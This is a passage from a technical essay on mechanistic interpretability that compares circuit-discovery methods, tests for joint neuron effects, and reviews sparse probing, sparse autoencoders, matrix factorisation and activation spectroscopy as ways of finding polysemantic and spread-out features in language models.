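(z′ − z) · g,

where z and z′ are its signals on the ordinary and the corrupted input, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiving neuron's input. The estimate fails where the loss is flat. Suppose the loss is ReLU(1 − z), with z = 2 and z′ = 0. Replacing the signal raises the loss from 0 to 1, but the gradient at z = 2 is zero, so the score is zero as well. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore average the gradient over several points between the two inputs, a method they call EAP-IG. With points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the average gradient is −0.4 and the score is 0.8, much closer to the true change.

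Bleher ran ACDC, EAP and two versions of EAP-IG on the handcrafted networks. He created the corrupted inputs by reversing the sign of one or both coordinates, and set every method to keep as many connections as ACDC did. A circuit can contain only connections that exist in the network, so he compared only the links between the first and second hidden layers. These are four of the ten links in each monosemantic complex, and between a third and a half of those in the polysemantic ones.

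Across four methods and eight sets of inputs, the method kept every comparable link in 26 of 32 comparisons. EAP-IG with one measure of the output did so for all eight sets, ACDC and the other version of EAP-IG for seven each, and EAP for four. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen link from the complex scores higher than a randomly chosen other connection. It averaged 0.86, and the lowest was 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5.

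The agreement is weaker in the other direction. Over the 32 comparisons, the methods kept 105 of 112 comparable links, but they also kept 103 connections that are not in the complexes. Of these, 68 start at a neuron that is silent on all the inputs in the set. On first-quadrant inputs, for example, x⁻ is always zero. Bleher's method can't suppress a neuron that is already off, so x⁻ has no outgoing links. ACDC can replace the zero with 2, the neuron's value on the corrupted input (−2, 2), which lowers Q₁ by 2.5. So a circuit can include neurons that matter because they stay silent, while the complex omits their outgoing connections.

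This comparison supports the forward links but not the new part of the method, because the backward links, the links within a layer and all the larger groups have no counterpart in a circuit. Agreement between two sets of connections is also limited evidence that either set explains the network. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP circuits could overlap strongly with reference circuits and still reproduce the model's behaviour less well than EAP-IG circuits. The reference methods can also give different results from each other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in language models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits preserved 79 to 99 per cent of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size preserved 2 to 15 per cent.

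### The neuron in the most groups

Bleher had hoped that a polysemantic neuron would stand out by belonging to many groups. In the polysemantic design, the neurons d₁, d₂, d₃ and their copies mix the coordinates. Each of these six neurons belongs to between two and seven maximal groups across the four complexes. But F, the neuron that represents the fourth quadrant, belongs to 14, more than any other neuron.

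Counting each set of neurons only once doesn't solve the problem, since F would still belong to five maximal sets and the others to between one and three. In the monosemantic design, each sign detector belongs to six maximal groups and each quadrant neuron to ten. The detectors have only one meaning each, but they belong to more groups than d₂, which belongs to two. No cutoff on the number of groups would separate the neurons that Bleher designed to be polysemantic from the rest.

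F belongs to so many groups because it switches on whenever the input approaches the fourth quadrant, no matter which neuron the method suppressed to move it there. Bleher notes that F could count as polysemantic with respect to the three features that inhibit it. But that would mean choosing the features after seeing the result, and the method would still not have identified the six mixing neurons.

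Barez and colleagues' definition, which requires an intervention to affect the behaviour tied to each concept, works better here. The value of d₁ is 1.5 both at (2, −0.5), where only x is positive, and at (−0.5, 2), where only y is positive. Setting d₁ to zero lowers the network's first-quadrant output from 1.5 to 0 at both points. The detector x⁺ is active only at the first point, so it doesn't meet the definition. However, this check requires a list of candidate features, which counting groups was supposed to make unnecessary.

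### Comparing joint and separate effects

Bleher's test never compares the effect of a joint suppression with the separate effects. A corrected test would suppress the two neurons separately as well and calculate, for every input,

I = Δ(a, b) − Δ(a) − Δ(b),

where Δ is the fall in the target's activation. It would then check whether I is consistently above or below zero by more than a margin. Suppose a and b are both 1 and we can set each to zero without changing the other:

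| Target | Before | Loss without a | Loss without b | Loss without both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AND: ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial backup: 1 − ReLU(1 − 0.7a − 0.7b) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 |

In the last row, the separate losses add up to 0.6, but the joint loss is 1. Each neuron can partly replace the other, so the full loss appears only when both are suppressed. Bleher's test would give the same result for all four rows, since joint suppression has an effect in each.

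Bleher describes Q₁ as working like an AND gate for x⁺ and y⁺ and lists its absence from the triangles as a failure of the method. However, a corrected test would find no interaction on first-quadrant inputs either, because Q₁ equals x⁺ + y⁺ there. At (1, 1), suppressing either detector lowers Q₁ by 1, and suppressing both lowers it by 2. Sánchez, Papamarkou and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Model for Higher-Order Network Dynamics*, call an effect higher-order only if it can't be written as a sum of separate contributions, so the effect on Q₁ doesn't qualify. The network selects a quadrant only when it compares its outputs. The test would therefore need a different target, such as the final answer, to find a joint effect of the two detectors.

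The triangles the method did find are no better evidence of joint effects. In the polysemantic design, suppressing d₁ at (2, 2) raises F from 0 to 2. Suppressing the copy of d₁, or both together, moves the input along the same path and has the same effect. In the monosemantic design, suppressing x⁺ alone at (2, 2) raises Q₂ by 2, compared with about 2.2 for joint suppression. The extra 0.2 arises because the joint path takes the input further into the second quadrant.

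These examples also point to a difficulty with the corrected test. When the method suppresses Q₁ "alone" at (2, 2), x⁺ also falls to zero, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of Q₁. A researcher could look for a path that turns Q₁ off while holding x⁺ constant. One exists here, straight down to (2, −1.6), but d₁ and its copy can't be separated this way. Setting activations to zero would separate the effects, but it would bring back the unnatural states that the method was designed to avoid.

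For three neurons, the test would also have to subtract the effects of pairs. The general formula, which Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use for components of language models, gives

I = Δ(a, b, c) − Δ(a, b) − Δ(a, c) − Δ(b, c) + Δ(a) + Δ(b) + Δ(c).

A group of k neurons requires 2ᵏ − 1 suppressions, or 31 for a group of five.

In trained models, removing several components together can have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. Gong and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model's score for the right name exceeded its score for the wrong one by 2.57. Three attention heads, components that move information between words, normally supply the name, and eight others serve as backups. The reductions in this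 difference from removing each head separately added up to 0.67, but removing all eleven together reduced it by 1.30. For random sets of the same size, the joint effect was about equal to the sum of the separate effects.

Bleher's requirement that all smaller groups be present would tend to exclude such backups, because they do little until the main components fail. Gong and colleagues avoid the problem by removing the three main heads first and then measuring how much the effect of removing each remaining head grows. This identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score calculated from the intact model. But the researcher has to know the main heads beforehand. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that doesn't require this. Corrupting one signal at a time finds all the inputs to AND gates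 and sums but can miss inputs to OR gates. Starting from a fully corrupted network and restoring one signal at a time finds the inputs to OR gates and sums but can miss those to AND gates. Using both procedures therefore distinguishes AND gates, OR gates and sums.

A corrected test should also look for joint effects smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which may be far more common. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a joint loss of 0.73 for two attention heads in a particle physics classifier, while their separate losses add up to 2.24. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) tested groups of three features in a biological model and found a joint effect below the sum in 94.1 per cent of cases and above it in 0.14 per cent. The paper concludes that the model has no gates that require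 several features at once. This doesn't follow, because an AND gate also produces a joint loss below the sum, as in the table.

The sign of I therefore narrows down the possible mechanisms but does not identify which one is at work. The best way to validate a corrected test would be to run it on a system with a planted interaction and on an otherwise identical system without one. Sánchez and colleagues did this for statistical measures of group effects in simulated time series. Several measures detected a planted interaction when it was strong enough. Identifying the components involved became harder as the number of candidates grew, and the same problem would arise for groups of neurons.

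## Probing language models for single-neuron and spread-out features

A language model has too many neurons for anyone to suppress every possible group of them. Researchers can instead start with one feature, such as whether a text is in French, and look for the smallest set of neurons they can use to detect it. In 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* did this for more than 100 features, using a tool called a sparse probe.

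### A classifier that reads only k neurons

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged. A linear probe computes a score from the activations of one layer,

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b,

and predicts that the feature is present if s is above zero. A k-sparse probe can give a nonzero weight to at most k neurons.

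Choosing the neurons is the difficult part, because even the smallest model in the study has 2,048 neurons per layer, which form about 300 trillion groups of five. The researchers therefore shortlisted the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the feature. For small k, an optimisation algorithm then found the best group of k neurons on the shortlist. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, retrained, and repeated this until k neurons were left.

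They scored each probe by its F1, which combines precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

How F1 changes with k indicates how many neurons carry a feature. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Neurons the probe can read (k) | F1 for feature A | F1 for feature B |
|---|---|---|
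| 1 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Feature A appears to sit in one neuron, since reading more neurons hardly helps. Feature B appears to be spread over about three.

Three neurons together can detect B when a single neuron can't, because their other meanings differ. Suppose each of B's neurons outputs 1 when B is present and 1.5 for an unrelated phrase, with a different phrase for each neuron. On a single neuron, any threshold low enough to detect B also lets that neuron's phrase through. But the three activations add up to 3 when B is present and only 1.5 for any one of the phrases, so a threshold of 2 on the sum works.

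### Word pairs and the language of a text

The study used seven models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from the Pythia family released by the research group EleutherAI. The features included parts of speech, capital letters, programming languages and the occupations of people mentioned in a text.

The clearest spread-out features were word pairs such as "social security", which mean something different from their separate words. The researchers probed for 21 of these pairs, using texts with only one of the two words as negative examples. Many single neurons distinguished the pairs from the negative examples almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

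The researchers found three neurons in one layer whose summed activations separated the word pair "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed. Each neuron also responded to other things. The pair is therefore a polytopic feature that uses polysemantic neurons. Looking only at the examples that activated the neurons most strongly would have hidden this. When the researchers searched 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) for the "prime factors" neuron, 16 of its top 20 examples were pieces of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

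As in the toy networks, features can share neurons most easily if they rarely occur together. Word pairs never occur together, because only one pair can end at each token.

A rotation of the layer could also spread a feature over several neurons. To check for this, the researchers compared the 50 most predictive neurons in a layer with the 50 most predictive directions from a random set. The neurons predicted the features better, so the features are at least partly aligned with neurons.

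The weights provide less direct evidence. In roughly the first quarter of the layers, neurons tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, as we would expect from the toy models if many features share neurons. But a neuron that detects just one word pair also needs a negative bias, like the AND neurons in the Boolean networks, so the weights are consistent with widespread sharing but don't prove it.

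Other features seemed to have their own neurons, mostly in the middle layers. The researchers found neurons for French text, code in the programming language Go, and US patents. The Go neuron responds to the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. Such context features apply to most of a text and affect many predictions, so it could be worth giving each one its own neuron to avoid interference.

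Setting one of these neurons to zero mainly damaged predictions in its own context. In the smallest model, suppressing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent. In the largest model, which has about 43 times as many neurons, suppressing the corresponding neuron raised it by only 0.2 per cent. Other neurons in the largest model may also carry information about French, even though a probe can detect French from a single neuron.

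### The effect of model size

To compare models of different sizes, the researchers trained probes with k ranging from 256 down to 1. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature. This was clearest for programming languages and facts about people. The number of neurons changed little for parts of speech and word pairs, and for some of the simplest features, such as properties of the plain text, the smallest models used the fewest neurons.

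The paper suggests two opposing causes. A larger model can learn rarer features and represent some of them with their own neurons, which improves the score at k = 1. It can also split a broad feature into narrower ones, which lowers that score. For example, a small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, shouting and constants in code. A probe for capital letters would then need several neurons, although a probe for each narrower feature might need just one. We therefore can't tell directly from the trend with model size whether features become more or less polytopic.

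### What a probe can't settle

When a probe needs several neurons to detect a feature, that feature may be several narrower ones. A model could have separate neurons for football players, basketball players and baseball players, and a probe for athletes would need all three. To tell this apart from a spread-out feature, we can check which neurons fire together. If only one fires for each athlete, the three represent separate sports, but if all three fire for the same athlete, they may share one feature.

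That check fails for a combination of features. The researchers found neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. A model could identify a living female footballer by combining these with a neuron for football. All three would fire together, and the probe would do poorly at k = 1 and well at k = 3, just as for a polytopic feature. But each of the three features would be represented by one neuron, as in Olah's example of the green square.

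Poor labels can have the same effect. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, one neuron responded to every passive verb, but also to neighbouring prepositions and some participles. Another responded to most verbs but not to passive ones. Neither matches a standard grammatical category, so a probe for such a category may need extra neurons to make up the difference. High precision with low recall suggests that a neuron represents something narrower than the label, and high recall with low precision suggests something broader, although a polysemantic neuron also produces the second pattern.

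Success at k = 1 doesn't show that a neuron has only one meaning. Suppose a neuron fires on 99 per cent of the tokens in paper titles and on one in 1,000 other tokens. In a test with equal numbers of both, its F1 would be above 0.99. But if only 500 of every million tokens in ordinary text belong to titles, the neuron would fire on about 495 title tokens and 1,000 others. The study found a similar case, in which a neuron detected titles with an F1 above 0.95 but fired more often on other text, mostly section headings.

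Success at k = 1 also doesn't show that the feature is absent from other neurons. If five neurons carry the same information, a probe can succeed with only one, so a researcher looking for the smallest set would miss the other four. The paper recommends removing the neurons already found and searching again. Even then, only an intervention can show whether the model uses that information.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

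Haider and colleagues used a simpler measure to look for polysemantic neurons. They took texts sorted into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews from IMDB. For each class, they averaged each entry's absolute activation in a layer's hidden state and selected the 30 per cent of entries with the highest averages. They counted an entry as polysemantic if they had selected it for more than one class. In a version of GPT-2 trained to classify the reviews, the two classes shared more than 60 per cent of their selected entries.

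Some of this overlap would occur by chance. GPT-2's hidden state has 768 entries, and each class gets about 230 of them, or 30 per cent. Two random selections of that size would share 30 per cent of their members, or about 69 entries. An overlap of 60 per cent is about 138 entries, twice what chance would produce.

Even that comparison is too favorable, because some entries have large activations on almost every input. Suppose one entry averages 5 for both positive and negative reviews, while another averages 1 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones. A cutoff of 3 selects the first entry for both classes and never selects the second, even though only the second distinguishes between the two classes.

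A better baseline would come from shuffling the labels. Two random halves of the reviews have nearly the same averages, so the entries selected for each would overlap by close to 100 per cent. Compared with that, an overlap just above 60 per cent would show that the classes differ considerably.

Taking absolute values also means that an entry that is +3 for positive reviews and −3 for negative ones would be selected for both classes, even though it represents one feature, sentiment. The 60 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how many entries have several meanings.

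### Separate activation ranges

Haider and colleagues also claim that the activations for different classes occupy distinct ranges of the same neuron, with little overlap. For each class, they calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of an entry's activations and define its range as

μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ.

The activations for each class roughly follow a bell curve, so this range covers nearly all of them. Their own measurements, however, show that the amount of overlap varies widely:

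| Model | Texts | Comparisons with overlap below 25% | Comparisons with overlap above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Encyclopedia topics | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| GPT-2 | Encyclopedia topics | 66.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | News topics | 17.9% | 28.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Emotions | 4.4% | 41.7% |

The claim fits BERT and GPT-2 on encyclopedia topics but not Llama on emotions. Unlike Llama, BERT and GPT-2 had extra training to classify these texts, and learning to separate the classes may have created some of the separation. In GPT-2, the classes overlapped heavily in the early layers and began to separate only around layers 5 and 6.

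Even fairly well-separated classes can have overlapping ranges. Suppose the activations for two classes follow bell curves of the same width, with means two standard deviations apart. About 69 per cent of the second class's activations then fall within the first class's range, so suppressing that range would remove them too.

When Haider and colleagues suppressed entries completely to erase one encyclopedia topic from GPT-2, accuracy on the other topics fell by 15 percentage points. When they suppressed the entries only within the topic's range, it fell by 1.5 points, while accuracy on the target topic fell almost as much as with complete suppression. In Llama, accuracy on the other topics fell by 91 points with complete suppression and 66 with ranges, so even the more selective method doesn't come close to isolating one meaning in that model.

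### Circuits with few neurons

More recent work suggests that larger models perform some tasks with surprisingly few neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between "has" and "have" after phrases such as "the secretaries near the cars". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' scores. They kept the top neurons' activations and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average.

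About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, less than 0.05 per cent, were enough to preserve almost the whole difference, and replacing just those neurons removed almost all of it. This circuit was about as small as circuits built from the features of a sparse autoencoder. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the layer's output after its last weight matrix, where the axes have no special meaning and circuits were about 100 times larger.

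Arora and colleagues also asked the model questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most of their 50 questions, changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. But one neuron did not do the whole task, since their circuit for the Dallas question contained 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Altering one of these groups did not change the top answer.

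We can't tell from these circuits how many neurons each feature uses. Choosing the right verb involves finding the subject, recognising whether it is plural and raising the score of the matching verb. Two hundred neurons involved in this task could represent many single-neuron features or a few polytopic ones.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons without choosing tasks beforehand. For ten million pieces of text, they estimated how much each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B influenced the next word and kept the five most influential in each layer. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, divided the linked neurons into groups, and tested the groups on new text.

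One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured the effect of removing the group with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predictions stay the same. If the model had been certain of one word, a divergence of 0.7 would mean that the word's probability had fallen to about one half, and a divergence of 5 would mean that it had fallen below 1 per cent.

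Setting all six neurons to zero produced a median divergence of 4.99. The researchers then removed all the neurons in those layers except these six and four others that are important for many kinds of text. This left 10 of 86,016 neurons, but the median divergence was only 0.053.

The six neurons can partly replace one another. With the other neurons in those layers removed, the average divergence on 100 texts was:

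| Neurons removed from the group | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| The strongest and one particular other | 0.65 |
| Those two and one particular third | 2.20 |
| All except the strongest | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

If a feature is spread over six neurons, removing them one at a time would suggest that none of them matters, as with the partial backups described earlier. A probe could instead make it look like a single-neuron feature, because the probe would succeed at k = 1 if the strongest neuron alone were enough to recognise the context.

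Not every group has such backups. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

The method found thousands of candidate groups, many with fewer than ten neurons. Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of new texts, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. The other texts may depend on larger groups, or the method may have missed small ones. The method examines only the last position in each text and is sensitive to the data used to find the groups. Each time it divides the network, it assigns each neuron to only one group, so it can reveal polytopic features but is poorly suited to finding neurons that several features share.

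### Do most neurons have one meaning?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, argued in an essay that most neurons have one main meaning. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he estimates this is true of about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of that model's neurons. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that in the larger model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main meaning and another 7 per cent have two related functions.

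Cammarata also reinterprets the cat and car neuron in InceptionV1. He thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped contours, because it also responds to fox faces, pool tables and V-shaped flames, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Tests like this could reveal a hidden common property, and his reinterpretation weakens the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron. But V-shaped contours don't obviously explain why the neuron's synthetic images contained whiskers and furry legs.

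The high percentages depend on what counts as one meaning. Cammarata includes related offshoots, such as when a neuron responds to "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, thinks this definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, adds that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison. If a "pole" means either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron, a neuron whose two poles have unrelated meanings would count as two clean poles.

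The counting identity shows why the definition matters. If each of Llama-3.1-8B's 459,000 neurons had one meaning, and each feature used six neurons, like the group for "an", the model would have room for only about 76,000 features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* argues that GPT-3 probably knows about more people than its roughly five million neurons, and people are only one kind of feature. If language models represent that many features in their neurons, a neuron's "one main job" must often cover many narrower ones.

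## Extracting features and their shared neurons from language model activations

A sparse probe can only find a feature that someone has already named and labelled. If a neuron's main function includes many narrower ones, a list of named features will omit most of them. Three other methods need no labelled features. Two split a layer's activations into features, and the third searches for sets of neurons that jointly influence an output.

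### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder approximates the activations x of a layer as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each direction dᵢ has length 1 and contains one number per neuron. The strength fᵢ is never negative, and b is a constant. A single layer of weights computes all the strengths,

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ),

and training minimises

L = ‖x − x′‖² + λΣfᵢ,

where x′ is the reconstruction. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second pushes most strengths to zero on any given input.

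Each direction shows which neurons its feature uses, so the autoencoder's directions form a table of features against neurons, with weights instead of ones and zeros.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied this to a language model with one layer of 512 MLP neurons. They had first tried to avoid polysemantic neurons by training models with very sparse activations, in the extreme case with only one neuron active at a time. The neurons stayed polysemantic because sharing a neuron between features can lower the loss even when superposition is impossible. Suppose four equally common features never occur together, each predicts a different next word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, for a loss of ¾ ln 3,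 or 0.82. If it responds to two features, the model always guesses between two words, for a lower loss of ln 2, or 0.69.

They therefore left the model unchanged and trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion of its activations. One feature in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of those on which the feature was active and 98 per cent of those on which its strength exceeded 5. The feature did not respond to some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature was active instead.

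No single neuron matched the Arabic script feature. The researchers checked the 20 examples that most activated each neuron and found only one in total that was in Arabic script. The neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature's direction had weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and the three largest were negative. The neurons with those three weights become less active when Arabic is present, so a search for neurons that fire on Arabic would miss them.

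In a random direction of length 1 over 512 neurons, a typical weight is about 0.044, and about 12 weights would reach 0.1. The Arabic direction has 27 such weights, roughly twice as many, which suggests that it is partly aligned with neurons, though still spread over many of them.

To test whether the model used the feature, Bricken and colleagues subtracted it from the activations, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They also fixed the feature at its highest observed strength while the model continued a list of numbers, and the output shifted towards Arabic script. A second model with different random starting weights had a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the Arabic feature in the first model. Across features, the median correlation with the best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

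The researchers also shuffled the model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the autoencoder's features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of most of the others.

### Factorising the activations

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, use an older technique, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. They collect a layer's activations in a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token of text, and approximate it as a product:

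A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z is a feature's direction, and Y contains each feature's strength on every token. Only the strengths have to be non-negative, which is why the name begins with "semi". Features can therefore be added but never subtracted, though a single feature's direction can still raise the activations of some neurons and lower those of others.

The algorithm repeatedly holds Y fixed and calculates the best Z, then holds Z fixed and adjusts Y by multiplying its entries by positive factors. It has no encoder to train, and Y directly shows which tokens produced a feature.

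After each round, the algorithm keeps the largest 1 per cent of the weights in each direction and sets the rest to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gives every feature about 143 of a layer's 14,336 neurons. With 100 features, the average neuron belongs to about one feature, and with 400, to about four. The settings alone determine these averages, so we can learn about the model only from the pattern of sharing.

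The results also don't show that 1 per cent is the right figure. Shafran and colleagues measured how much more strongly features responded to sentences about their concept than to neutral ones. Keeping 10 per cent of the weights scored slightly higher than keeping 1 per cent in four of six Llama layers, but all the differences were small compared with the variation between features. Keeping 1 per cent worked best for steering, where the researchers amplify a feature and check whether the model writes about its concept.

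The factorised features steered text better than sparse autoencoder features in every layer tested, as judged by a language model. Some of the autoencoders were large public ones. Others were trained on the same 200 or so sentences as the factorisation. These were hard to train, because weak sparsity penalties left too many features active at once and strong ones left many features that never became active.

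### A shared core of neurons

Suppose a method extracts two features from five neurons:

- "Monday" has the direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 0).
- "Tuesday" has the direction (1, 1, 1, 0, 1).

The two features share neurons 1 to 3, their core, and differ in neurons 4 and 5. These activations are consistent with two explanations. The core may represent what the features have in common, that both are days of the week, while the other two neurons specify which day. Or the overlap may be accidental, as it is between random codes, in which case the core has no meaning by itself.

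Amplifying the core is inconclusive if we measure only these two features. Suppose the next layer computes each feature's readout by averaging its four neurons. Setting neurons 1 to 3 to 1 and the others to 0 then gives a readout of ¾ for both days, only because both use those neurons.

A better test uses a feature that played no part in identifying the core, such as "Wednesday". If the core means "day of the week", amplifying it should promote Wednesday too. If the overlap is accidental, amplifying it should promote Wednesday only when Wednesday happens to use the same neurons. A second test is to remove the core when the model is about to write "Monday". If the core means "day of the week", every day should become less likely, but Monday should stay ahead of the others.

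Shafran and colleagues found a core shared by the features for all seven days. Saturday and Sunday had additional neurons in common, as did the five working days. In GPT-2 Large, the researchers amplified the core and then the neurons exclusive to each day, and measured the change in the model's score for each day as the next word:

| Neurons amplified | Change for the matching day | Change for the other six days |
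|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared core | +4.7 to +6.0 for all seven days | |

The exclusive neurons raised their own day and lowered the other days in 40 of 42 cases, so they suppress the alternatives as well as add detail to the core.

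Chance can't explain a core like this. If seven features each used a random 5 per cent of the 5,120 neurons in a GPT-2 Large layer, the expected number of neurons common to all seven would be about 0.000004. The weekday features also had little overlap with randomly chosen features, so the core doesn't simply consist of neurons that are active for everything.

It is less certain that the core means "day of the week". The measurements cover only the names of days, so the core might also promote months, other words that can follow "on", or words in general. If it raised every word's score equally, the model's predictions wouldn't change. The researchers identified the core from all seven days, so no day was left for an independent test. They also only amplified neurons, which shows that the core can promote weekdays but not that the model depends on the core to write them.

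In a wider experiment, Shafran and colleagues looked for the same structure in other concepts. They factorised the features a second time to obtain broader "parent" features, then compared the words that parents and children promoted. In Llama-3.1-8B, 46 per cent of the children's top words were also among the parent's, compared with 5 per cent for unrelated features. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 37 per cent and 0 per cent.

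They conclude that the hierarchy belongs to the model and is not an artefact of the factorisation. The comparison does not fully support this, because the second factorisation approximates each child as a sum of parents. A child will therefore resemble its main parent whatever the network has learned, while an unrelated feature need not. Repeating the procedure on a network with shuffled weights would show how much of the overlap comes from the method.

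### Activation spectroscopy

Both methods so far describe activations as a sum, so neither directly tests whether neurons have a joint effect on the output. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, measure such effects for sets of neurons. They reduce each neuron to a value of 1 if it is on and −1 if it is off. Any output f of n such neurons is then a sum over all possible sets S,

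f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · (product of the values in S),

and the coefficient f̂(S) measures the joint contribution of the neurons in S.

Suppose the output is 1 when two neurons are in the same state and −1 when they differ. Then f = x₁x₂. The coefficient of the pair is 1 and that of each neuron alone is 0, so a study of single neurons would find nothing. If the output were x₁ + x₂, the pair would have a coefficient of 0. For two neurons,

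f̂({1, 2}) = ¼[f(1, 1) − f(1, −1) − f(−1, 1) + f(−1, −1)],

which is a quarter of the interaction in the four-condition experiment described earlier for "late" and "party".

A layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ sets of neurons, far too many to test individually. But the squared coefficients add up to a fixed total, and the search can estimate from samples how much of that total comes from a whole family of sets. If a family's share is too small, the search discards it without testing the sets in it.

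Real networks produce only some of the possible on–off patterns, so Reing and colleagues count the output as zero for the rest. If two neurons always turn on and off together, either can replace the other in any set, which can make a simple relationship look complex. A filter removes such redundant neurons from the sets.

The filter can understate how many neurons a polytopic feature uses. If the three core neurons in the weekday example always switched together, the search would keep one and record the other two as redundant, so the sets alone would show only one of the three.

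The researchers tried the method on RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to classify emotions in short texts. In layer 10 they found sets of up to four neurons. Interventions on at least one of these sets changed the classification of 32.4 per cent of 6,400 sentences. In 0.96 per cent of cases, intervening on individual neurons and on the whole set gave different results. For one sentence about a horror film podcast, intervening on neuron 700 alone changed the predicted sentiment, but intervening on it together with neurons 436 and 744 did not, because the other changes cancelled its effect.

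This is an example of a joint effect in a trained model, but such disagreements were rare. The 32.4 per cent is also hard to interpret without the same interventions on random sets of neurons for comparison. Reducing activations to on or off also discards how active each neuron is. The researchers checked that no two activation vectors in their experiments had the same on–off pattern, but with hundreds of neurons, almost any two inputs would differ in at least one neuron.

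Dropout switches off random neurons during training so that a network can't rely on any one of them. When a classifier of handwritten digits was trained with more dropout, the sets became smaller and redundancy increased. How far a network spreads its features may therefore depend partly on its training.

### When the method determines the number of features

A sceptic could object that these methods create the features they report. The weekday example makes the problem concrete. Suppose the data contain only the activations for Monday and Tuesday, equally often, and we choose how many features to extract:

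| Features allowed | Directions | Neurons per feature | Polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1, ½, ½) | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 and 4 | 3 |
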